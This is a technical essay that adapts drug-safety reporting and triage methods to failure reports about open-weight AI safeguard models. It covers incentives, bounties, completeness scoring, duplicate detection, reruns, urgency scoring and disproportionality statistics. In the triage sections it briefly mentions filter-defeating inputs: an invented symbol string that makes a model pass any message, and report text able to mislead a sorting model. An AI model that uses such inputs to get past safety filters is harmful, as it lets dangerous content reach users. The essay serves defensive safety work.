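The effect of educational interventions also fades. Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues (2024), in *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance to improve the knowledge, attitude and the report*, pooled five randomised trials, four from Portugal and one from Spain. Their odds ratios are close to the ratio of reporting rates when reports are rare. The odds ratio was 17.0 four months after a workshop, 4.0 after eight months, 3.5 after twelve and 3.1 after sixteen. Telephone calls had an odds ratio of 4.3 after four months and no clear effect later.

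Repeating the training may not restore the effect. In northern Portugal, each additional report from the first round of workshops cost €20.31 in staff time, travel and materials, while each one from a second round three years later cost €123.81. Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues found the staff less receptive the second time, because they already knew the subject and didn't seem to think they needed another workshop. For a safeguard model, a short reminder inside the moderation software would probably be a better second step than another webinar.

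### Easier reporting

*Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* (Potlog Shchory, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) compared one Israeli hospital with two others. For five months, staff at the first hospital saw posters, attended lectures and received text messages, and the researchers visited them twice a week. They also had binders on the wards for writing down reactions. Staff at the other two hospitals had only the health ministry's website. Over the whole study, the first hospital produced 288 reports and the other two produced 48 in total.

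Of those 288 reports, 285 came through the binders and three through the website. The binders may therefore explain much of the difference that the study attributes to the whole campaign. But they were not enough by themselves, since reporting fell almost to its old level after the campaign ended. Routledge and Bracchi describe a similar result at a hospital that made forms easier to find and reminded doctors to use them. Reports rose about fivefold from 24 a quarter, then fell quickly when the spoken reminders stopped, although the forms were still there.

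Estimates of how much electronic reporting increases the number of reports vary widely. One review found an almost 14-fold increase, with a confidence interval from 5 to 33, while a meta-analysis of seven hospital studies found that information systems roughly doubled the number. The lower estimate seems safer to rely on because many of these studies started from only a handful of reports.

Having someone other than the doctor do the paperwork looks particularly promising. On five wards of a Danish hospital, a dedicated staff member completed the report from the electronic records whenever a doctor asked for help. Reports rose 5.4-fold, though from only 2.5 a month. The centre in northern Portugal sent staff to three hospital allergy departments to collect cases and fill in the forms, which a doctor then signed. This brought in 321 reports in two years at €1.96 each. Adding a link to the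 reporting form in hospitals' electronic records brought in 136 more reports than before, at €15.59 each, but the increase could have been due to chance.

The cheap reports all concerned patients with allergies, so a centre that relied on them would learn a lot about drug allergies and little about other harms, such as liver damage. Similarly, if the developer of Model A telephoned three friendly deployers every month, it would learn mostly about the kinds of failure those deployers encountered.

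### Fees, prizes and fines

In an Irish experiment published in 1990, junior doctors received a fee worth about €3 for each report they completed and handed to a designated colleague. Reporting rose almost 50-fold over six weeks, from a very low level, and fell substantially within six weeks of the fee ending. The fall suggests that the fee mattered, but Routledge and Bracchi point out that the researchers could not separate its effect from that of having a colleague to hand the report to.

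A Swedish study came closer to testing a reward by itself. Doctors in one county received two lottery tickets, worth about €5, for each report. They reported 62 suspected reactions, up 59% from 39 in the same period a year earlier, while a control county stayed at 50. With numbers this small, treating the four counts as independent gives a 95% range from a 9% fall to a 2.8-fold rise, so the tickets may have had no effect. In a survey by the same researchers, 78% of respondents thought that paying individual reporters was not a proper way to get more reports.

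A hospital in Henan, China, paid staff 20 renminbi (about €2.50) for each adverse drug reaction they reported and fined them 50 renminbi for each one they did not. Reports rose steeply from fewer than four a month, but the number of serious ones did not. It is impossible to say whether the bonus or the fine had more effect. The hospital could enforce the fine only because pharmacists searched patients' charts for unreported reactions. A developer of an open-weight model has no such charts and no power to fine anyone, and whether the law should require reporting is a separate question.

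In a Shanghai hospital, by contrast, reports of serious reactions increased the most. *Multifaceted interventions for improving spontaneous reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2017) compared two periods of five and a half years. In the second, the hospital paid 20 renminbi per report, gave 8,000 renminbi a year to the best department, trained its staff, circulated alerts about serious reactions and moved reporting online. Reports rose from 557 to 832, and serious ones from 21 to 258. But the hospital also treated many more patients, and the overall rate stayed at slightly more than one report per 10,000 patients. New limits on antibiotics may have prevented some reactions, so reporting could have improved even though the rate didn't change.

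With so many changes at once, nobody can tell which of them worked. The same is true of most studies that combine methods. One review estimated that combined programmes raise reporting about ninefold, but the confidence interval includes no effect.

For safeguard models, small payments make the most sense where reporting takes real work, such as the monthly audits by volunteer deployers. They make less sense for reports of a single missed message, because a payment may cost more to process than it is worth and people may stop reporting when the payments end.

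### Deployers' engineers

A deployer's engineers can send the most useful reports because they have the logs, the model file and the settings, but their employer also has the most to lose. A report that Model A has missed messages about self-harm for three months is an admission that the platform left those messages unanswered. A customer might cancel a contract over it, and a lawyer in a later case might use it to show that the company knew. The examples may also contain customers' data that the company promised not to share. An engineer can avoid these risks by quietly adding a keyword rule or switching to another model, and the company then gains nothing from reporting.

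Generating reports automatically would reduce the work and exposure involved in reporting. When a moderator overturns a verdict, the moderation software already holds the score, the threshold and the policy. It could add the file's checksum and the version of the inference engine, leave out the user's message, and save the result as a draft. The engineer would only have to check the draft, add a safe example and decide whether to send it.

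*Community pharmacists’ knowledge and perspectives of reporting adverse drug reactions in Australia* found that 91.8% of the pharmacists surveyed agreed that reports filled in automatically from their dispensing software would encourage them to report, while about 65% said the same of payment. People don't always do what they say they would in a survey, but the Danish and Portuguese results support the same conclusion.

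The software should not send every draft automatically. A moderator may overturn a verdict because the forum made an exception for one user, and false alarms alone could produce thousands of drafts a week. The software could instead group similar cases and prepare a monthly summary that includes the number of messages checked, so the developer could also calculate the rate of reported failures.

An engineer may still need a way to report without naming the company. An intermediary could keep the reporter's contact details, pass on the technical facts and relay any questions. If the platform is so large or unusual that its policy text would identify it, the report could quote only the relevant rule. That would make the failure harder for the developer to reproduce, since a model can behave differently when the other rules are missing.

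### Content moderators

Moderators usually see a message the model missed before any engineer does. Many work for outside contractors, under confidentiality agreements and hourly review targets. Time spent on a report makes the target harder to meet, and a moderator who contacts the developer directly may breach their contract. Volunteer moderators have no such contract, but they have to write reports in their own time.

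Moderators may also fear blame, since reporting that the filter missed a message may lead people to ask why it then stayed visible for nine hours. Nurses face a similar problem. A participant in the hospital focus groups described in *Perceived barriers to reporting adverse drug events in hospitals* said, "If nurses think that we will criticize them, they won't report."

The simplest remedy is a button in the moderation software with a label such as "the filter should have caught this". One click would record the case, and an engineer or a designated volunteer would do the rest of the reporting, as the member of staff in the Danish hospital did for doctors. Managers should keep these clicks out of moderators' performance ratings. If they reward clicks, moderators will press the button too often, and if they treat each click as a sign of slow work, moderators will stop pressing it.

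Moderators also need to hear what happened to their reports. In *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, health workers in Uganda all complained that they received no feedback. One had reported several cases of lost libido among patients taking the HIV drug dolutegravir and saw no result. "After a while we quit reporting," the health worker said. Others still sent reports but stopped filling in all the details. In the Australian survey, 22.4% of pharmacists agreed that their reports led to no results or action.

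It is harder to show that replies increase reporting, because most studies that included feedback combined it with lectures or reminders. One of the more encouraging examples is a programme in Wales that set a national benchmark for reporting by general practitioners and gave them regular feedback. Reporting stayed higher for at least four years, much longer than the effect of a typical workshop lasts. However, the benchmark may have mattered more than the feedback.

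Replies take so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify sending them. The developer should give the hypothetical moderator a case number at once and later tell her, in a sentence, whether it reproduced the miss and what it plans to do. It should also tell her if it concludes that the forum's policy was at fault. Without a reply, she will assume that nobody read her report, and the forum will not know that it has a rule to fix.

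### Affected users

The people a safeguard model affects seldom know that it exists. Drug safety schemes have trouble reaching patients even though every medicine packet contains a printed leaflet. In a survey of 1,600 people in Wales, only 18.4% said they knew how to report a side effect to the Yellow Card scheme. Immediately after watching a short video, 71% said they knew, but people who know how to report do not necessarily do so. Patients' reports did not increase during a six-week campaign in Scottish pharmacies in 2011 or in the following year.

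A campaign asking the public to report safeguard failures to developers would probably do even worse. Using the complaints people already make would be more practical. According to *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia*, patients with side effects are more likely to tell a doctor or pharmacist than the manufacturer. For users, the equivalent of the doctor or pharmacist is the platform. If a reader flags a post or a writer appeals a removal, the platform can check what the model decided and report a failure, and the user doesn't need to know the model's name.

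Reporting a failure can expose a user's private messages or draw unwanted attention to their account. A teenager who wrote about hurting herself should not have to show the message to more strangers, and someone whose post the filter wrongly blocked may not want more attention. To limit this, the platform can report only the filter's verdict and the type of content by default, and ask the user before sharing anything else.

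Reports from users would still overrepresent some groups. Education was linked to reporting in three of the 13 studies of patients, and in all three the better-educated patients were more likely to report. An English-only complaints page would add to the imbalance and keep out many of the people who could reveal a weakness like Model A's.

### Outside researchers

Researchers who test safeguard models have a stronger motive to report, because finding flaws can advance their careers, but this motive can also lead them to delay. Inman's list of reasons doctors don't report includes ambition, meaning that a doctor holds back cases to publish them. Ambition came up in only two of the 65 studies of health professionals, but publishing is a larger part of an AI researcher's job. A developer can reduce the conflict by agreeing on a publication date with the researcher at the start and crediting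 them in the release notes for the corrected version.

Public credit has some precedent in medicine. In 2015, the British medicines regulator gave a prize to two doctors who had reported that interferon beta, a drug for multiple sclerosis, could damage small blood vessels. There is little evidence that such prizes lead other people to report. Credit should be optional, since a deployer may feel punished if its name appears beside a safety failure.

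Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that when a flaw affected several models, they often had to fill in many forms with largely the same information to inform everyone concerned. Some people instead post their methods for defeating a model on social media, which takes a minute. FLARE-AI reduces the repeated work by letting people send one report to many recipients.

Researchers face less legal risk when they test open-weight models than when they test hosted ones. Someone who tests a hosted model may break the company's terms of use and lose their account or face a legal claim. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone run gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral on their own computer and try to make it fail. Researchers still face legal risk if they test a flaw on a live platform, collect real users' messages, or come to possess illegal images.

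Longpre and colleagues describe "safe harbour" protections for good-faith researchers as essential. These are promises not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules, such as avoiding private data and giving the company time to respond. The developer of Model A could publish such a promise in a paragraph, but it would bind only the developer. The forum would have to make its own promise before a researcher could safely test its live filter. Neither promise could excuse a crime.

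A safe harbour alone is unlikely to increase reporting much. In the medical studies that asked about legal fears, an average of 19.5% of respondents gave them as a reason for not reporting, a lower share than for almost any other reason in the table. However, researchers who attack systems for a living may face more legal risk than doctors, and a developer gives up very little by offering a safe harbour.

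### Bug bounties and AI-written reports

A bug bounty can attract skilled people who would otherwise spend their time elsewhere, but it can also attract worthless reports, especially now that AI can write a convincing one in seconds. The curl project, which makes free software for transferring data, has attracted both. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* (2026) that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

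Curl started its main bounty programme in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of the reports it received were correct, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% as people sent in AI-generated reports of problems that did not exist. One report from May 2025 described an attack on a function that did not exist in curl and included a fake record of a debugging session. Stenberg later said he had wasted far too much time on it.

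According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), curl paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. If one report in twenty earned $500, the sender would make $25 per report on average, which is a poor return on two days' work but an excellent one on two minutes with a chatbot.

Stenberg tried several remedies before he gave up on the bounty:

- He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. After three or four reports, people stopped admitting it.
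- He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day.
- He shamed them publicly, which helped somewhat but did not stop the reports.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, rejected charging a fee to submit a report because handling international payments and refunds would create work and the fee would deter some people with real findings. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports and moved its reporting from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, to GitHub.

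The flow of reports soon fell, but GitHub's tools proved unsuitable, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. Reports then came in at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem and that 15–16% of the reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, although almost all reporters now used AI. By those figures, curl was receiving reports of at least six times as many real vulnerabilities per month as in 2025.

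The effect of ending the bounty is hard to separate from that of AI tools, which improved around the same time. Other evidence suggests that money was only part of the problem. There was no comparable rise in reports over the preceding year at Ruby, Node and Rails, three software projects that paid bounties, but someone from a project that had never paid one told Stenberg that its reports had risen by 600%.

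Good reports can overwhelm a project too. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. Before it advertises for more reports, a small company that publishes a safeguard model should decide who will read them.

A bounty for safeguard models would face a further problem: genuine misses are easy to produce. HaloGuard 2.0 missed 6.4% of harmful replies in one test. Anyone could have an AI write 10,000 harmful messages, run them through a filter with that miss rate, and claim about 640 rewards the same day. The reports would all be true, but the developer might learn nothing new from them. A bounty should therefore pay for a weakness, such as a language or a type of wording in which the model does much worse, and require statistical evidence, as the 2024 DEF CON event did. It should pay once for each weakness, however many examples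 someone finds.

Invented reports should be easier to expose than they were for curl. If a report is complete, a program can rerun the case and check in seconds whether the model gives the claimed verdict. A person still has to judge whether that verdict was wrong, so the check does not replace sorting the reports.

Public ridicule, one of curl's defences, might deter people who send junk, but it would also give honest reporters reason to fear looking foolish, a fear that already stops many health professionals from reporting. Limiting how many reports a new account can send would do less harm, since an honest moderator rarely has more than a few.

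A ban on AI-written reports would exclude people who have no other practical way to write one. The invented moderator may need AI to explain a Portuguese message to a developer who reads only English. Stenberg now complains mainly that AI-written reports are too long, and says that in a good one, a human briefly explains the problem in the first paragraph. A developer could likewise ask for a few sentences from the person who saw the failure, in whatever language they prefer, with any AI-written detail underneath.

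## Sorting reports by validity, cause and urgency

A moderator's report can establish that a safeguard model gave a wrong verdict, but the moderator seldom knows why it happened or how many other deployers have the same problem. Triage should answer both questions, and it has six steps:

1. Check that the report is complete, and ask for anything missing.
2. Merge it with any other report of the same event.
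3. Rerun the failure.
4. Find which part of the system caused it.
5. Decide how urgent it is.
6. Tell the reporter the result.

This order keeps people from spending a day rerunning a failure that a colleague has already explained. But someone should read every report on the day it arrives, even if it lacks a version number, because it may describe a danger to life.

### Scoring completeness

Drug safety centres can use vigiGrade to score how complete a report is. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden developed it for VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of reports. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* lists the ten items vigiGrade covers: the type of report, the country, the kind of reporter, the patient's age and sex, the reason for treatment, the dose, the time between starting the drug and the reaction, the outcome, and a free-text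 account.

A complete report scores 1. According to *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, a missing time to onset halves the score, a missing age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment each cuts it by 30%, and any other missing item cuts it by 10%. A report needs more than 0.8 to count as well documented, so one that lacks only the patient's age does not qualify. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* puts the share of well-documented reports at 11.3% for that country in 2017 and cites 13% for 3.3 million reports worldwide.

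The most valuable item in a report about a safeguard model is an example that someone can run. A similar score could start at 1, halve if the example is missing, and fall by 30% for each of the other items missing, which are the model file, policy text, settings and observed output. Suppose the invented moderator first writes only that Model A passed a message about self-harm. That report scores 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.17. The score rises to 0.35 once the forum's technical volunteer adds the file and settings. Adding the policy text raises it to 0.5, and adding the reworded example raises it to 1. Staff should use the score to decide what to ask for next.

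A complete report can still be false. CVEs are numbered entries in a shared public list of known software vulnerabilities. The security firm JFrog found that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The fake entries still reached the American government's database, one of them with the maximum severity score of 10.

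### Finding duplicates

Two drug reports are duplicates if they describe the same reaction in the same patient. This happens when a doctor and a pharmacist both report the reaction, or when nobody links a follow-up to the first report. Duplicates inflate the counts, so staff need to merge them before analysts look for patterns.

*A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method for finding duplicates among the 44 million reports in VigiBase. The software compares two reports only if they share a drug and a broad class of reaction. It adds up evidence for and against a match from the drugs, reactions, age, sex and dates. Sharing a rare drug counts for more than sharing paracetamol, and missing information mostly counts neither way. If the total passes a threshold, the software flags the pair.

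In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that a doctor judged to be real duplicates. Recall is the share of known duplicates that the software found, which varied between test sets.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Older method, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New method, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New method, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

Each precision figure comes from only 100 flagged pairs, so chance could explain part of the gap between 41% and 54%. Even with the new method, almost half the flagged pairs of drug reports were false matches, so a person should check each pair before merging it.

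The older method did far worse in some countries. It would have removed 5,679 of one African country's 19,042 reports as duplicates, yet none of the 15 flagged pairs that the doctor checked were real duplicates. The method measured how rare a drug was worldwide, so it could mistake reports about two different patients for duplicates when both took a medicine that was common in that country but rare elsewhere. The new method uses each country's own frequencies and would have removed 286 reports.

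The same mistake could occur with languages in a database of safeguard failures. If most of its reports were about English, two reports of missed Portuguese messages about self-harm would look like duplicates, and the software might merge the invented forum's case with one from Brazil, so the developer would see one case instead of two. To avoid this, the software should measure how rare a detail is among reports about the same language.

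| Matching field in a drug report | Matching field for a model failure |
|---|---|
| Drug | Checksum of the model file, and the original model it came from |
| Reaction | Miss or false alarm, and the type of content |
| Patient's age and sex | Deployer, language and policy |
| Dates | Time of the verdict |
| Number of an earlier report | Deployer's internal case number |
| No equivalent | The model's score, to as many decimals as possible |

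The score could be an unusually good field for spotting duplicate reports, because Kasa and colleagues found that identical runs of a classifier give identical scores. If two reports about the same file and settings both list a score of 0.18274916, they very probably concern the same message. This does not work if the reporters round the score to 0.18.

Software projects use "duplicate" more loosely than drug safety centres do. A project can close a second report of a known flaw because one repair covers both. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, notes that duplicates also arise when several people run the same AI tools on the same code. A drug safety centre, by contrast, keeps two reports of the same reaction if they concern different patients. The developer of a safeguard model should link all reports of the same fault, so that staff investigate it once, but merge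 only those about the same message.

### How drug safety specialists judge cause

An assessor who receives a drug report has to judge whether the drug caused the reaction, usually without being able to test it. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes two common approaches. In one, the WHO-UMC system, the assessor follows deliberately loose guidelines to make an overall judgement of certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (while waiting for more information) or unassessable.

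The Naranjo scale, published in 1981, scores the answers to ten questions about whether a drug caused a reaction. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a definite cause, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. Suppose a rash began after a patient took a drug (2 points), faded when she stopped (1), had no other likely cause (2) and was already a known reaction (1). The total of 6 makes the drug a probable cause. If the rash returned when she took the drug again, 2 more points would bring the total to 8, which is still in the probable range.

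Assessors often disagree about whether a drug caused a reaction. Kappa measures their agreement and is 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) had four people assess 44 cases from a Brazilian hospital. Kappa was 0.20 with the Naranjo scale and 0.36 with the WHO-UMC system. Three of the four were pharmacy students, which may have lowered the figures. But in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators used the Naranjo scale on 40 cases and reached a kappa of only 0.45.

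More explicit questions did not reliably improve agreement between assessors. Mouton and colleagues compared the WHO-UMC system with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart based on Naranjo's questions. Pairs of experienced assessors agreed exactly on 34 of 48 cases with the WHO-UMC system (kappa 0.61) and on 22 of 48 with the flowchart (kappa 0.27). Whichever method they used, one assessor favoured "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely".

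### Finding the fault by rerunning

Unlike a doctor, a tester can usually repeat the failure safely. The first run should copy the reported file, policy, settings and content exactly. If the failure reappears, the tester changes one element at a time, restoring each one before changing the next.

| Change | If the failure disappears, suspect | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a derivative with the original weights | Compression or further training | The derivative's maker |
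| Replace the policy with one short, plain rule | The policy's wording or length | Usually the deployer |
| Use a different inference engine | The engine, or the way it prepares the model's input | The engine's makers or the deployer |
| Use the developer's suggested threshold | The deployer's threshold | The deployer |

The invented forum already uses the original weights and a threshold of 0.5, so two of these changes do not apply. Suppose the reworded Portuguese example scores 0.21 again, 0.21 with another engine, and 0.24 with the rule "Flag messages about self-harm". Changing the engine or the policy barely affects the score, so the tester can send the case to Model A's developer as a probable model fault.

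Suppose a parenting site in Lisbon reports a similar miss. Its compressed copy of Model A scores the site's example at 0.12, but the original weights score it at 0.71. So that report should go to the maker of the copy, even though the two complaints looked the same when they arrived.

Testing four changes one at a time takes five runs, including the first, while testing every combination would take 16. The shorter method can mislead if there are two faults. For example, if the forum's policy were badly worded and its threshold too high, correcting either alone might change nothing, and the tester would wrongly blame the model. One extra run with all the changes together guards against this. If two changes each remove the failure on their own, the fault probably lies in the combination, as when a compressed copy fails only in one engine.

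### When the answer varies

A model that writes out its reasoning, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, may generate text partly at random, so it can flag a message on one run and pass it on the next. As with rare harms in drug trials, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the share of runs that fail. If a message fails 30% of the time, a single rerun has a 70% chance of missing the failure. Nine reruns reduce that chance to 0.7^9, or about 4%, but rarer failures need many more runs.

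| How often the input fails | Reruns for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Nine runs without a failure do not show that the reporter was wrong, because they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%. The tester also has to repeat the runs after each change to the system, because a single correct verdict may be due to chance rather than the change. Staff should record how often the system failed, such as "3 failures in 10 runs", because at that rate a platform that received 1,000 such messages a month would let about 300 of them through.

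### When nobody can rerun the failure

The tester may be unable to access private or illegal content, but someone legally allowed to hold it can make the same changes and send back only the scores. In other cases the evidence is missing, for example because the forum deleted the message under its privacy rules or nobody recorded which version of the model was running.

When nobody can recover the original messages behind a report, staff have to judge the cause from a written account, as drug assessors do. They can borrow the assessors' labels, such as "possible" and "unassessable", and should not close the report as invalid. Three "possible" reports from different deployers may be a good reason to write new test messages on the same subject.

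### An urgency rule

The rule below adds up points for severity, breadth of use, reproducibility and known exploitation.

| Factor | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | | Nuisance, such as spam | Harm to a person, such as harassment | Serious, such as danger to life or child sexual abuse |
| Breadth | One deployer's set-up | One derivative, language or subject | Most users of the model | |
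| Reproducibility | No failure after enough reruns | Not yet rerun, or impossible to rerun | Failure seen again | |
| Exploitation | None known | The method is public | People are using it | |

Staff should start on a report with 8 or 9 points the same day, and on one with 5 to 7 points within three working days. Reports with 4 points or fewer can wait for a monthly review, unless they score 3 for severity, in which case staff should start within three days. Here is the rule applied to three invented reports about Model A.

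| Invented report | Severity | Breadth | Reproducibility | Exploitation | Total | Start work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses Portuguese messages about self-harm | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | Within three days |
| A string of symbols makes the model pass any message, and spammers are using it | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | Same day |
| A compressed copy flags posts about fish hooks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Monthly review |

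The symbols get 3 points for severity, even though only spammers are known to use them, because the same trick would let a death threat through. The exception for serious failures prevents delays when nobody can reproduce the failure. For example, if a filter on one site missed an adult grooming a child in private messages, the report would get only 4 points (3 for severity and 1 for reproducibility). Without the exception, it would wait up to a month.

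Staff should judge breadth from the reruns, since the number of reports depends heavily on who sends them. A failure that occurs with the model's original weights at the usual settings can affect anyone who gives the model similar content. How much weight this rule gives each factor is a matter of judgement, and assessors may apply the rule as inconsistently as they apply the Naranjo scale. Before adopting it, a developer could ask two people to score the same twenty reports separately, then rewrite any definition they often disagree on.

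Software security teams already rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. This works reasonably well for the string of symbols. But the Portuguese miss involves no attacker, leaks no data and leaves the forum's software running normally, so it would score at or near zero despite the danger to a teenager.

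A CVSS base score also leaves out how many organisations use the software and whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to consider exploitation, their own systems' exposure and the effect on their business as well as severity. NIST, the American standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, now gives top priority to flaws known to have been exploited, according to The Hacker News (2026).

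### Staff and backlogs

Triage takes skilled people a long time. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl's seven-person security team received three or four reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour, but assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days. Just over a year later, in *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026, he described a period with about ten new reports a day. At three hours each, these would occupy almost four people full time. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey, according to *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

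Working faster may not be enough to keep up with reports. NIST's staff add details such as severity scores and affected products to CVEs. According to NIST (2026), they did this for nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) quotes a NIST computer scientist who said in April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." That month, NIST moved its backlog of CVEs from before March to "Not Scheduled" and stopped routinely adding its own severity score to new entries. Users can still email NIST to ask it to work on a particular CVE.

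The developer of a safeguard model should publish a similar rule before a backlog forms. If twelve reports arrive each week and staff can handle ten, 104 will be waiting after a year, however well staff rank them. Under the urgency rule, a fault in a widely used language may score higher for breadth than the same fault in a less common one, so reports about less common languages could wait longest. Staff could offset this by picking a few reports at random from the bottom of the queue each month.

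Outsiders could also help sort reports. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to post reports of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). Public labels show whether a report is awaiting assessment, dismissed or confirmed (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*, 2026), and anyone can dispute the decision. A safeguard developer could handle most false alarms this way, as long as the posts contain no private messages. The labels would also let reporters follow their cases without asking.

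### Using AI to sort reports

AI has made reports much cheaper to produce than to check. Stenberg's slides include an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000 in engineers' time, at half an hour per finding.

Senders can reduce this burden by checking their findings first. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, with code to reproduce each, and rated 44 of them as low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Code that reproduces a problem helps a maintainer confirm it faster, but the maintainer still has to decide how much it matters.

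Drug companies and regulators have tried automating parts of triage, with mixed results. The studies Ball and Dal Pan reviewed in 2022 measured performance with F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. In one industry study, the software scored up to 0.91 at extracting the reporter's occupation but as low as 0.36 at finding the sentences that described the reaction. Another program scored 0.76 to 0.79 at deciding whether a reaction was serious. At the Food and Drug Administration, software scored above 0.80 at recognising reports with enough information to assess. Current language models would probably do better at all these tasks.

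CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report from an international medical council, recommends more human oversight where an AI error could do more harm. For reports of safeguard failures, AI could safely extract version numbers, translate text, suggest possible duplicates and start the reruns, because a person can usually see and correct mistakes in these tasks.

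Using a model to judge severity or close reports is riskier, because the model may share the weakness being reported. If the sorting model also has trouble with Portuguese, it might rank the invented forum's report as minor for the same reason that Model A missed the message. A report may also contain text that defeats safeguard models, and that text could mislead the sorting model too. The developer should have a person read any report about a method for defeating filters, and have fluent speakers of each language regularly check a random sample of the reports that the sorting model ranked lowest.

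## Finding patterns in reports with statistics

One report of a missed Portuguese message may come down to an unusual turn of phrase, but ten from different deployers suggest a fault in the model, if somebody notices that they are related. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's podcast episode *How to perform better disproportionality analyses* describes how Ed Napke, a Canadian drug safety specialist, looked for such patterns in the 1960s. He put colour-coded reports into a cabinet of open pigeonholes and looked more closely wherever one colour began to stand out.

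Drug databases have long been too large to search for patterns by hand. Analysts now use disproportionality analysis to check whether one kind of problem makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports.

### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, several developers pool their reports about safeguard models in one database. It holds 2,000 reports, including 200 about Model A. An analyst wants to know whether missed Portuguese messages about self-harm make up an unusually large share of Model A's reports.

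| | Missed Portuguese self-harm messages | All other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 24 | b = 176 | 200 |
| Other models | c = 54 | d = 1,746 | 1,800 |
| Total | 78 | 1,922 | 2,000 |

These misses make up 12% of the reports about Model A and 3% of the reports about other models. Dividing 12% by 3% gives the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR:

PRR = (a / (a + b)) / (c / (c + d)) = 0.12 / 0.03 = 4.0.

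The calculation needs only reports, which makes it attractive for open-weight models, since nobody knows how many messages they have checked.

Some of the difference could be chance. To get a 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × s), where

s = √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)).

For Model A, s is 0.234 and the interval runs from about 2.5 to 6.3. Another check is the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the four counts lie from those the analyst would expect if model and failure were unrelated. With a standard correction for small numbers, and with N as the total number of reports, it is

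χ² = N × (|ad − bc| − N/2)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 36.5.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.8 less than 5% of the time.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. It equals ad / bc, which is 4.4 for Model A, with an interval from 2.7 to 7.3.

The information component, or IC, compares the observed count with an expected one. Portuguese self-harm misses make up 78 of the 2,000 reports, or 3.9%. If Model A were typical, it would have 3.9% of 200 such reports, or 7.8. Then

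IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)) = log₂(24.5 / 8.3) = 1.56.

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 about four times as many. Adding 0.5 to both counts pulls the IC towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. This hardly changes Model A's IC but has a large effect when counts are tiny. Suppose a little-used model has ten reports, one of them about a missed threat in Icelandic, and the whole database has only two such reports. The expected count is 0.01, so the raw ratio is 100. Shrinkage lowers the IC from 6.6 to 1.56, which happens to be the same as Model A's.

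The two cases differ in how much evidence stands behind them, and the lower end of the 95% interval reflects this. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses the approximation

IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−3/2).

This gives 0.88 for Model A and −2.2 for the model with one Icelandic report.

### The usual thresholds

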